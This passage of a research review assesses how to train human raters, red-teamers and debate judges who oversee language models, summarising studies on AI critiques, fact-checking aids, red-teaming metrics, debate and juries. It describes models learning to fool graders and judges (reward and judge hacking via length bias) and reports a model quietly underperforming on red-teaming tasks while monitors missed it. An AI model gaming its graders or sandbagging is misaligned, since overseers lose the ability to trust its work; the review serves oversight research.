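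A newer experiment gives independent evidence that a fixed grader becomes less reliable as a model trains on its scores, although the grader was an AI. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained models to write stories or plan research, using a weak AI as the grader and a stronger AI in place of a human expert. The expert's scores for the work rose at first, then fell as the model learned to get high scores from the grader in ways the expert did not value. When Ye and Benton retrained the grader on the expert's written comments about the model's latest work, the model improved about 80–100% as much as it did when the expert graded everything. When they only added examples of the comments, or rules based on them, to the grader's instructions, the model improved at most about 35% as much, and repeating the update brought little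 further gain. If human raters become less reliable in the same way, a single training course at the start of a project will not be enough.

### What a trained rater would change

Wen and colleagues used only experienced raters and did not compare them with more or less skilled ones, so readers have to infer the effect of training from how the models fooled people. The programming raters seem the easiest to help. A short course could teach them to test programs with very large inputs and unusual cases instead of two or three simple ones. They would catch many programs that only looked correct.

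If raters took the course before producing the training data, it would also change what the model learns. If the reward depended on harder tests, the model would have to write better programs to earn it. This would move the reward closer to the perfect one, under which the models misled people far less. The model could still exploit any kind of test that the course left out. A course given after training could only help raters catch mistakes the model had already learned to make.

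In the reading task, training would probably help less, because raters had too little time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most people need about 15 minutes to read. Raters could learn to check whether a quotation appears in the passage, but training would not enable them to read the whole passage in the three minutes they had. To get better ratings of such answers, a company might do better to pay raters for more time.

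### AI-written critiques

Researchers have put more effort into assisting raters than into training them, partly because an AI assistant can read a whole passage in seconds. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), raters who saw these critiques found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries. When people had written the summaries to mislead, the critiques raised the share of raters who spotted the intended flaw from 27% to 45%.

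In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did the same for computer code. They compared CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs, with contractors from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs. It also reported more bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with its critiques were more thorough than contractors working alone, and they reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

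McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the contractors did worse than the AI, starting with the most important: the contractors wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular software library, and some of the bugs were very hard to find. Training might well fix the first. A medical reviewer in the *BMJ* experiments likewise stopped after listing three fatal flaws, and it is easy to tell reviewers to keep going. Lack of knowledge is a reason to hire specialists or to send each program to someone who knows the library.

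The same paper has an example of why agreement between raters can be misleading. A second rater gave a poor rating to only 6% of the ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. McAleese and colleagues then had CriticGPT look for problems in such answers. Where it reported one, they showed its critique to a rater, who found a serious problem 24% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the AI had picked out the more suspicious answers and because reading a critique can lead a rater to see a problem that isn't there. But both of the original raters probably missed many of the same flaws.

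### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

Whether AI assistance helps raters depends a lot on what the assistant shows them. Jain and colleagues tested this with 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Raters, who could search the web, judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched for evidence, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it up to 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that reached the same verdict.

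The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, while a single online worker's rating was right 75.1% of the time on average. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less. On these, the majority vote of several raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' majority vote for these sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, more often than either people or the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, however, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

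They then tested nine forms of assistance, each on a separate group of about 70 people. The table shows how three of the ten groups did on the 280 difficult sentences. The 45% figure is calculated from the others.

| What raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
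| Also the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts relied on them too much, a pattern known as automation bias. They did very well when the AI was right but considerably worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, even though they had read several warnings that it could make mistakes. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not eliminate the problem either.

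Search results with selected quotations were the only form of assistance that significantly improved raters' accuracy overall. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The evidence is not very strong, because even if all nine forms of assistance were useless, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result this striking. Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference (68.7%). Showing raters two opposing AI arguments did not help either (64.9%), although the arguments were long and came from a model that had not been trained to debate.

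In a later round, raters with search results and quotations handled the difficult sentences, and the AI handled the rest. Together they were right 91.3% of the time, two percentage points more than the AI with unassisted raters. Jain and colleagues credit the assistance, but they compared these raters with people from the first round. Many of the later raters had practised the task in the meantime, so the gain may have come partly from practice.

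### Practice against assistance

The final round of the experiment makes this explanation more plausible. By then, the accuracy of the average unassisted rating on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, unassisted raters were right 74.1% of the time, slightly more often than less experienced raters with quotations had been. Quotations no longer made a significant difference to the experienced raters' accuracy, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered it to 70.0%.

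So practice seems to have helped about as much as the best assistance, and it made the assistance unnecessary. This is encouraging for training, but it is not a proper test, because nobody was randomly assigned to practise or not. Those who kept coming back may have been better at the task to begin with, and some had also checked facts for other teams. Majority votes, which the combined system uses, improved less. Their accuracy rose to 85.8%, from a starting point that the paper gives as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another.

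This study also measures accuracy as agreement with the specially trained fact-checkers. Their verdicts are a better standard than a researcher's preference, since they checked facts and the researchers reviewed some of the verdicts. But the study cannot reveal mistakes that the fact-checkers shared.

### Randomised training

A better test would randomly assign raters to training or no training and compare their accuracy on questions with known answers. A search of arXiv for papers published since 2025 found no such experiment with people who rate language models. The search did not cover medical databases, news or the wider web, so such an experiment may exist.

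The closest experiment found for this report used a simple computer game. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare two short drives by a delivery vehicle. The vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups of ten. They taught the first group to prefer the drive that had collected more points so far, and the second to prefer the drive that had made better decisions, even if those decisions had not yet earned points. They taught the third group the game but no rule for comparing drives.

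People who received either kind of training followed the rule they had learned more closely than the untrained group did, but this did not always produce a better AI. The AI learned to play nearly perfectly more often from ratings based on good decisions than from untrained people's ratings, while ratings based on points so far led to comparatively poor play.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested whether the training transferred. They taught people a rule in the delivery game, then had them compare a spaceship's flights in a new game with different scoring. People taught the simpler rule, about points, still followed it. Those taught to look for good decisions, the rule that had produced the better AI, followed it no better than untrained people. The researchers suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a new game had tired them out.

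## Training red-teamers

Raters judge the answers they are given, but red-teamers also have to think of requests that might produce bad ones. People can ask a chatbot almost anything, so nobody knows how many failures a red-teamer has missed. This makes it hard to tell whether training has made someone a better red-teamer.

### Counting failures

Suppose two people each spend an hour testing a shopping chatbot. Dana gets it to invent guarantees for 30 products. Eli finds that it invents guarantees, recommends an unsafe heater for a bathroom and reveals another customer's address. Dana has ten times as many findings, but the engineers learn more from Eli, who found three kinds of problem.

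A fair measure of red-teaming skill has to include coverage (how many areas of the system's behaviour a person explores), severity (how much harm the failures they find could do) and novelty (how many of those failures the developers did not already know about). It also has to allow for the time spent, since anyone will find more in a week than in an hour.

Researchers more often report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. This rate depends heavily on what they count as an attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded. That is 3.4% of attempts, but the reported success rate is 12.7% because the organisers divided by the number of sessions instead.

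Red-teamers' success rate also depends on the model they attack. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid red-teamers succeeded at 36.2% of their tasks against one model and 11.7% against a version with extra safety training, although they made more attempts per task against the second. A comparison of trained and untrained red-teamers is therefore fair only if both groups attack the same model.

In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) recommend measuring severity by scoring the user's request separately from the model's response. They also advise agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts, and having subject experts judge the results. They work for Scale AI, which sells services to AI developers, but the advice is sensible.

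Rewarding red-teamers only for success can reduce the variety of their attacks. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained automated attackers this way and found that they came to repeat attacks similar to ones that had already succeeded. After 12 rounds against a model that did not change, their score on a measure of retained variety had fallen to 0.50. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) explains that a model tested with similar attacks learns to resist only a narrow range of them. People paid only for successful attacks have a similar incentive, though neither experiment tested people.

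### How much people differ

For an early large study of human red-teamers, Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to make an AI assistant "behave badly" and collected 38,961 attacks (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). The workers got a short list of example topics but otherwise chose their own approach.

About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks, but producing more attacks doesn't mean a worker was more skilled. To estimate skill, Ganguli and colleagues had another model score how harmful the assistant's worst reply in each conversation was. By this measure, only some workers were particularly effective.

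The counts were partly misleading because some workers wrote a template asking for an insult, then submitted it many times with different words in the blanks. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, so reusing a template was an easy way to earn more.

People also disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. When three reviewers judged 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original worker was only 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a simple verdict of success or failure, it was 0.49. A worker's apparent skill would therefore have depended a good deal on who judged the results.

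All these red-teamers still left large gaps in the attacks they tried. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks involving computer code, even though the models had learned some Python. Anthropic's own staff also found kinds of attack that worked but never appeared in the workers' data.

Later public exercises have been much bigger. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 competitions and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an exercise that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. But these totals do not show how success was spread among participants.

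In a smaller classroom study, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students, most of them new to red-teaming, looked for failures in a shopping chatbot. Each student worked for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it, and half had the help first. By their own judgement, 35 of 71 found nothing in either round.

Luck could explain much of the difference between the students who succeeded and the half who found nothing. Each student made only about eight attempts, and few attempts succeeded. If all the students had been equally skilled, about 28 would still have found nothing. A company that selected red-teamers with such a short test would often mistake luck for skill.

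### Telling people where to look

Red-teaming organisers can assign people particular risks, or give them broad directions and hope that a varied group will explore widely. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found both approaches in use and criticised red-teaming as a whole for lacking structure.

Google DeepMind's STAR method gives people much more specific instructions. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, had 225 red-teamers hold 8,360 conversations with one of Google's models. A computer filled in a template for each conversation, with random values for most of the details:

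- which rule in the safety policy the red-teamer should get the model to break
- how hard to push
- what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information
- a topic, which the red-teamer chose before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, which demographic group to target

Weidinger and colleagues then compared the topics of these conversations with topics from three other sources: Anthropic's study, a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and real conversations in which users had reported a problem. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and used software to sort them all into 20 clusters by meaning. The last column is calculated from their counts.

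| Source | Three most common themes | Share of conversations in those three clusters |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | Gender bias, racism, medical topics | 56% |
| Anthropic | Help with malicious acts, explicit stories, crime | 52% |
| DEF CON | Refusals, personal data, passwords | 43% |
| Real user reports | Advice, software, refusals | 55% |

STAR's instructions led its red-teamers to concentrate on the subjects the researchers had chosen, while people with open instructions clustered on subjects nobody had prioritised. Within the chosen subjects, STAR's attacks covered most combinations of race and gender fairly evenly, so Weidinger and colleagues could see that the model produced stereotypes about women of colour more readily than about white men.

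The claim in the paper's abstract that STAR improved coverage has less support. By the table's count, STAR's conversations were slightly more concentrated than those in the other two exercises, partly because it deliberately focused on hate speech and stereotypes. The comparison also shows only what people tried, not which failures they found. The exercises used different people, models and rates of pay, and Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not controlled.

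### Examples and suggestions

Beginners often need help to get started. *WeAudit* (2025) studied people looking for harmful stereotypes in AI-generated images. Examples of earlier findings gave users ideas, but two of the 11 users in an early test looked at only the first few examples and then tried mostly similar things. A practitioner at an AI company had seen the same thing happen with small sets of examples.

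Park and colleagues measured this more carefully. In the assisted round, an AI suggested what to try, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. The average student's success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Students also tried more strategies (3.3 on average, up from 2.5) and more kinds of product (3.1, up from 2.5), but the number of kinds of failure they targeted barely changed.

The class as a whole had covered every listed strategy and type of failure without help, so suggestions like these may be more useful to someone working alone than to a company that pools the findings of a large group. They may also narrow a group's search if everyone receives similar ones. Six students said the suggestions had influenced or limited their ideas.

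The higher success rate may partly reflect a change in response bias. The students decided for themselves whether an attempt had succeeded, and in the assisted round the AI reported a possible failure in 89% of the chatbot's replies. With the AI's help, students rated 43% of replies as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% without it. Some thought the AI reported too much. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which round they came from.

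The wording of instructions may affect how well red-teamers do. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 versions of five sets of instructions from real exercises with human red-teamers, using an AI attacker. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. With definitions of harm, the success rate was 15.1%, compared with 18.7% without them.

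These differences may have other causes, because whether a version had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals it came from. People may also react differently than AIs do. Feffer and colleagues think a formal definition of harm may trigger an AI's tendency to refuse, which would not be a problem for a human red-teamer. They call for studies with people.

### Guidance, practice, knowledge and talent

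A person may be good at red-teaming because of clear guidance, long practice, knowledge of a subject or natural talent. The evidence is strongest for guidance, which clearly changes what people try. None of these studies randomly assigned people to a red-teaming course and later tested them without help, so they cannot show that guidance gives people a lasting skill.

People may learn from suggestions, though the evidence is weak. In the assisted round, the attempts students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% in the unassisted round. Several students said they had picked up ideas. But the students who chose to write their own attempts may have been more able, and the AI's reports may have made students more willing to call an attempt a success.

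Knowledge seems to help people more in recognising failures than in causing them. For each demographic group in STAR, Weidinger and colleagues assigned half of the attacks to members of the group and half to outsiders, and the two were about equally successful. When people judged finished conversations for hate speech, members of the targeted group said the model had broken the rule 50% of the time, compared with 41% for outsiders. Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether their crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to judge if dangerous instructions would work.

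In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts. That success rate is much higher than in Park and colleagues' study, but the tasks and standards differed too much for the gap to show the value of personal experience.

Selection could also explain a lot. Public competitions attract people who enjoy the work, and those who do badly can leave. If red-teaming skill is as stable as forecasting skill, a company could look for its best red-teamers the way the Good Judgment Project looked for superforecasters. It would need a long record for each person and good measures of how severe and novel their findings are.

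Research on debiasing suggests that a course could teach red-teamers to look for evidence that they are wrong, as training against confirmation bias does. A red-teamer with this habit might test a model harder on subjects where it seems safe. After finding a failure, they might try cases where the model should behave well if their explanation is right, to learn how far the problem extends. This is only a prediction, because the debiasing trials did not involve red-teamers. The training may also add little for people who have already been told to look for failures.

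### Sharing the work with automated testers

Automated testers are now much faster than people at many of these tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that an automated system from Anthropic beat human results in all but one of 24 tests of safety classifiers, within 48 hours. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the system, called Anvil, matched the human result in the remaining test. In one earlier search for flaws in protections against biological misuse, human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious failure on only one of eight test questions and weaker ones on three others.

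A course that only made people faster at such searches would now have little value. People may still be better at some less routine work. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attackers had higher success rates on most challenges, but that people sometimes did better on those that required creative reasoning. Automated systems have improved a lot since then, so people's advantage may have shrunk.

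*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues that human and automated testers have different jobs. A test starts with a list of harms, and an automated tester searches that list more thoroughly than a person can, but it will not notice harms that are missing from the list. Noticing them usually takes someone who knows the places and communities where people will use the system. Gaikwad therefore proposes measuring how efficiently testers search a given list separately from how quickly they add new kinds of harm to it.

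For example, Gaikwad gave a small open model 75 harmful requests in English and in five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 in the other languages. These numbers are rough because software translated the requests and judged the answers. The experiment only partly supports the argument, because software did everything after a person decided to include other languages, and an automated tester with broader instructions might learn to make that decision too.

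Some organisations already divide the work in a similar way. Gray Swan reuses attacks from its public competitions in standard tests of new models. One practitioner told Park and colleagues that "our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents".

Managing automated testers includes checking their work. OpenAI found that its model GPT-6 Astra had quietly held back on red-teaming tasks, and the company's monitors mostly missed this (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*). If an automated tester finds nothing, the model under test may be safe, or the tester may have held back.

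Park and colleagues' students did little checking. When the AI reported a failure, they chose the same category for it as the AI did 96% of the time, and they submitted 150 of its 160 draft reports unchanged. Red-teamers who supervise automated testers may therefore benefit from practice with planted errors, as the students in the spacecraft experiments did. The practice would need to include both missed failures and false reports, because practice with one kind of error did not protect the spacecraft students from the other.

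## Training debate judges

A debate judge has help that most raters and red-teamers lack, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge still has to decide whom to believe. Researchers have run several experiments with human judges, but mostly to test whether debate works rather than whether training improves judging. A debate may correct a judge's belief about one question without making them better at judging the next debate. Developers can also train AI judges, but success there would not show that people can learn to judge debates.

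### A session from the judge's seat

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the judge's job in detail. Nineteen people at New York University, most from its debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Each question was about a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words that only the debaters could read. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one.

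1. The judge reads the question and both answers, and says how likely each answer is.
2. The debaters write opening statements of up to 750 characters without seeing each other's. Up to 250 of these can be quotations from the story, which the software marks as genuine.
3. The judge asks questions or comments, and gives new probabilities.
4. The judge either stops or pays a small penalty for another round.
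5. After the verdict, everyone learns the right answer.

The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A perfect score is 0, and a judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. The formula penalizes overconfidence heavily. A judge who is right 74% of the time but always claims to be 95% sure averages −1.18 even without extra rounds, which is worse than always saying 50%. The same judge would average −0.83 by claiming to be 74% sure.

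The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Nobody contradicts the expert, so the judge has to work out alone what the expert left out. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human approval, where a model may learn to sound right to someone who can't check its answers.

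| | Sessions | Judges right | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

When the experts were human, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, a statistically significant difference. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at defending wrong answers, so its judges had less need of an opponent to expose it. Judges' scores, which included a penalty for extra rounds, were better on average than a coin toss only in debates between people. The penalty explains part of this, but overconfidence seems to have lowered their scores more.

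Earlier debates had been less successful. Carro and colleagues cite experiments by Parrish and colleagues (2022) in which debates of only one or two turns did not make judges more accurate on questions of the same kind. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, later used such stories with AI debaters. AI judges that could not read the story reached 75.6% accuracy with debate, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge. Human judges did better than AI judges in every format. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made consultants more persuasive.

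### Practice, feedback and mistakes

The judges at New York University had something close to training. They learned the right answer after every debate, filled in a survey about what had happened and could see their rank on a leaderboard. Michael and colleagues gave this feedback so that judges could adjust their strategy after mistakes. But the main results don't show how much the feedback helped, because every judge got it and the results don't compare early verdicts with later ones.

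The debates began in February 2023 and the consultancies in June. If practice made judges better in general, the later start should have favoured consultancy, but consultancy did worse. This makes debate's lead somewhat more convincing, though the participants also changed over those months.

Some judges did much better than others. The best two judged a total of 36 debates between people and were right in all of them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. If the best two judged 18 debates each, a judge of average ability would have had about a 4% chance of matching either record. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain any one judge's record, but it is a more plausible explanation here because these two were the best of a larger group. The records are a reason to try selecting judges, but they don't show that practice produced the skill.

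Michael and colleagues also examined why judges went wrong. Judges reached only about 24 wrong verdicts in the debates between people, and each could have several causes.

| What went wrong | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| The honest debater left out important evidence | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% |
| The dishonest debater played to the judge's false intuition | 29% |
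| The judge stopped after one round | 25% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% |
| The judge stopped right after changing sides | 8% |

Michael and colleagues think further training of judges could remove many of these errors. Stopping too early looks like the easiest to fix. It contributed to about eight wrong verdicts, and if waiting had reversed all eight, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. Judges would hardly need training for this because, as Michael and colleagues point out, the rules could require another round after the first one and after any change of mind.

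A course would be more useful against missed arguments and false intuitions, which no simple rule prevents. It could also teach judges to be less certain, since they were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident. But it would not have supplied the evidence that honest debaters left out.

### Correcting a belief

Judges in these experiments had no prior opinions about the stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical views, and had them judge factual claims about the disease with help from GPT-4o. The table shows how often judges were right before and after each kind of session.

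| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate led consultancy in final accuracy by 15.2% among mainstream judges and 4.7% among sceptical ones, though the lead among sceptics was small enough to be due to chance. The paper's abstract describes these leads as improvements from debate, but debate itself raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points.

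Debate had a large lead over consultancy among mainstream judges, mainly because lone consultants misled them. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct answer, the judge kept it only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges. So holding the accepted view of a subject did not protect people from a persuasive argument for a false claim about it.

Judges completed about nine debates on average. The table combines all the debates, so it cannot show whether they judged their last debate better than their first.

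Carro and colleagues gave each judge only one debate, so they could not measure whether judges improved with practice. They were testing whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs about science and technology. For example, one true claim was that a project by the US Army and the University of Hawai'i uses 3D printing of living tissue to treat injured soldiers. The paired false claim was that the project uses 3D printing to make military equipment.

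Carro and colleagues first asked people a general question about the topic, such as whether anyone had made human organs with a 3D printer. They then dropped surplus responses at random so that about half of the judges in each condition started with the wrong general view. No expert in the relevant fields checked the statements, and the claim about printed organs is debatable, so some judges classed as mistaken may have been partly right.

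The researchers analysed 507 people's decisions. The gain in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. In consultancy, 16 of 80 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Consultancy raised people's confidence by 16 points, compared with 10 for debate.

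These are good signs for debate, but 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, because with 92 people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%. The average is low partly because many judges started with a false view of the topic. Judges who started with a true view went from 62% to 70%, and the others from 20% to 44%.

Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carries over to related questions. In a separate group of 89 people, 50.6% answered a question correctly before reading a debate on it, and 58.4% then correctly answered a second question on the same topic. After correction for multiple tests, the 58.4% was not significantly different from guessing (p = 1.0). The second question may also have been easier than the first.

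They point out that 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% in the main experiment. But the margin of error on the difference runs from about 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is too wide to show that the two results are equal.

### Judges who notice manipulation

A course for debate judges would probably warn them about rhetorical tricks. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) provides some evidence on whether noticing them helps. AI debaters argued over who was guilty in four detective stories. In most debates, one side tried to manipulate the judge by padding its argument, using professional-sounding jargon, reasoning fallaciously or returning repeatedly to the facts it had presented first. That side accused the real culprit in half of these debates and an innocent person in the other half.

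Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the tricks shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study had too few judges to determine which tricks worked. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an ordinary attempt at manipulation might have less effect.

About 30% of the judges who saw a manipulative debate correctly identified the manipulative side afterwards. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, but their accuracy was about the same (52% versus 51%). The manipulative side was right half the time, so distrusting it was as likely to lead judges to the wrong answer as to the right one.

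The question came after the verdict, so people may also have called a side manipulative because they had already decided against it. They reported manipulation in 55% of the manipulative debates and 49% of the ordinary ones, so they could barely tell the two apart (d′ of about 0.17). Teaching judges to spot manipulation might therefore just make them more suspicious, as the fake-news games did to their players.

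Experience did not seem to help. People who said they had judged debates or taken part in them, or that they knew about the trick in question, were no more accurate than others. All the judges had completed a practice debate with feedback explaining how to compare the two sides' evidence, but they were right only about 52% of the time. Because everyone got the same practice, the experiment can't show whether it helped.

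It does show how a plausible lesson, that judges should look for physical evidence, could go wrong. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. But almost all of this advantage came from one story about a stolen necklace, where marks in the carpet showed who the culprit was. In that story, judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time and the others 25%. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others, and in the two hardest stories hardly anyone relied on it.

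Trainers could draw another bad lesson from the results on speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the first speaker. But the right side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may just have been easier.

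### When debaters learn the judge's weaknesses

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tricks to use. A debater could also learn such tricks during training without being told, because they help it win. This is judge hacking, which Google DeepMind researchers observed with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). A model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and the same model in a second role criticised them. The researchers trained this model in both roles, but did not train the weaker model that judged whether each solution was right.

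Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so the judge's approval rose while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak (74.7% versus 72.6%) and stayed there much longer.

But this worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the criticisms. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless the rules restrain them. They also acknowledge that a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle point.

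The researchers fixed a weakness in the judge here by changing the debaters' rules. The same fix is available for human judges, and it doesn't depend on judges remembering their training. It works only for weaknesses that someone has found and that a rule can block.

Another experiment with AI judges suggests a habit that people could learn, which is to check a critic's objections. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired weaker judges with stronger debaters on programming and logic puzzles. A critic made the judge more accurate in three of the five pairings. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising right answers, and the judge summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them.

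Both problems occurred in the same two pairings, so it is unclear which mattered more. Nobody trained these judges to check claims. A course could teach people this skill, but human judges who can't see the evidence, like those who could not read the stories, have little to check claims against.

### Juries

Developers could combine the verdicts of several judges instead of training individual ones. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) gives an argument for this. A dishonest debater can win by steering the argument towards a mistake that judges reliably make, but cannot plan on random errors. A jury whose members have different weaknesses may be harder to exploit, because an argument that fools one member may not fool the rest.

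Carro and colleagues tested this on their existing data. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and gave more weight to the votes of people who said they were more confident. These groups would have been right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. With simple majority voting, they would have been right 43.1% of the time before and 62.5% after.

Most of these gains come from the debates themselves. In a largely overlapping set of judges, about 61% of individual verdicts after a debate were right, so weighted voting added perhaps four points. Weighted voting still takes little effort, since it requires no course. Letting people discuss the debate for a few minutes made them more confident but no more accurate (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

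Voting helped least in the half of the groups where most members had started with the wrong view of the topic. After the debate, these groups' weighted votes were right 44.4% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the other groups.

Weighting votes by confidence can also backfire. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges who were at least 85% confident in a verdict were right 75% of the time. Liu and colleagues' most confident judges were right less than half the time. A debater who learns to make a few jurors confidently wrong would benefit from the weighting, because those jurors' votes would count for more.

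The makeup of a jury seems to matter more than its size. When Carro and colleagues used AI judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in juries of seven that mixed models and personalities. In juries of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though this drop could be due to chance. Expanding juries from three members to seven did not reliably improve accuracy.

### One course for every judge

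Training could make a human jury more like those seven copies. Suppose seven judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently. Their majority vote is right 87% of the time. A course then teaches them all a method that raises each judge's accuracy to 80% but leaves them all wrong on the same 20% of questions. The jury's accuracy falls from 87% to 80%, even though each judge has improved.

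An AI in training could make this worse by steering debates towards the questions on which the trained jury would all agree on the wrong answer. Testing the judges one at a time would show that the course had worked, but it would not reveal these shared errors. The results would look just as good if the test measured whether each judge had passed some threshold of ability.

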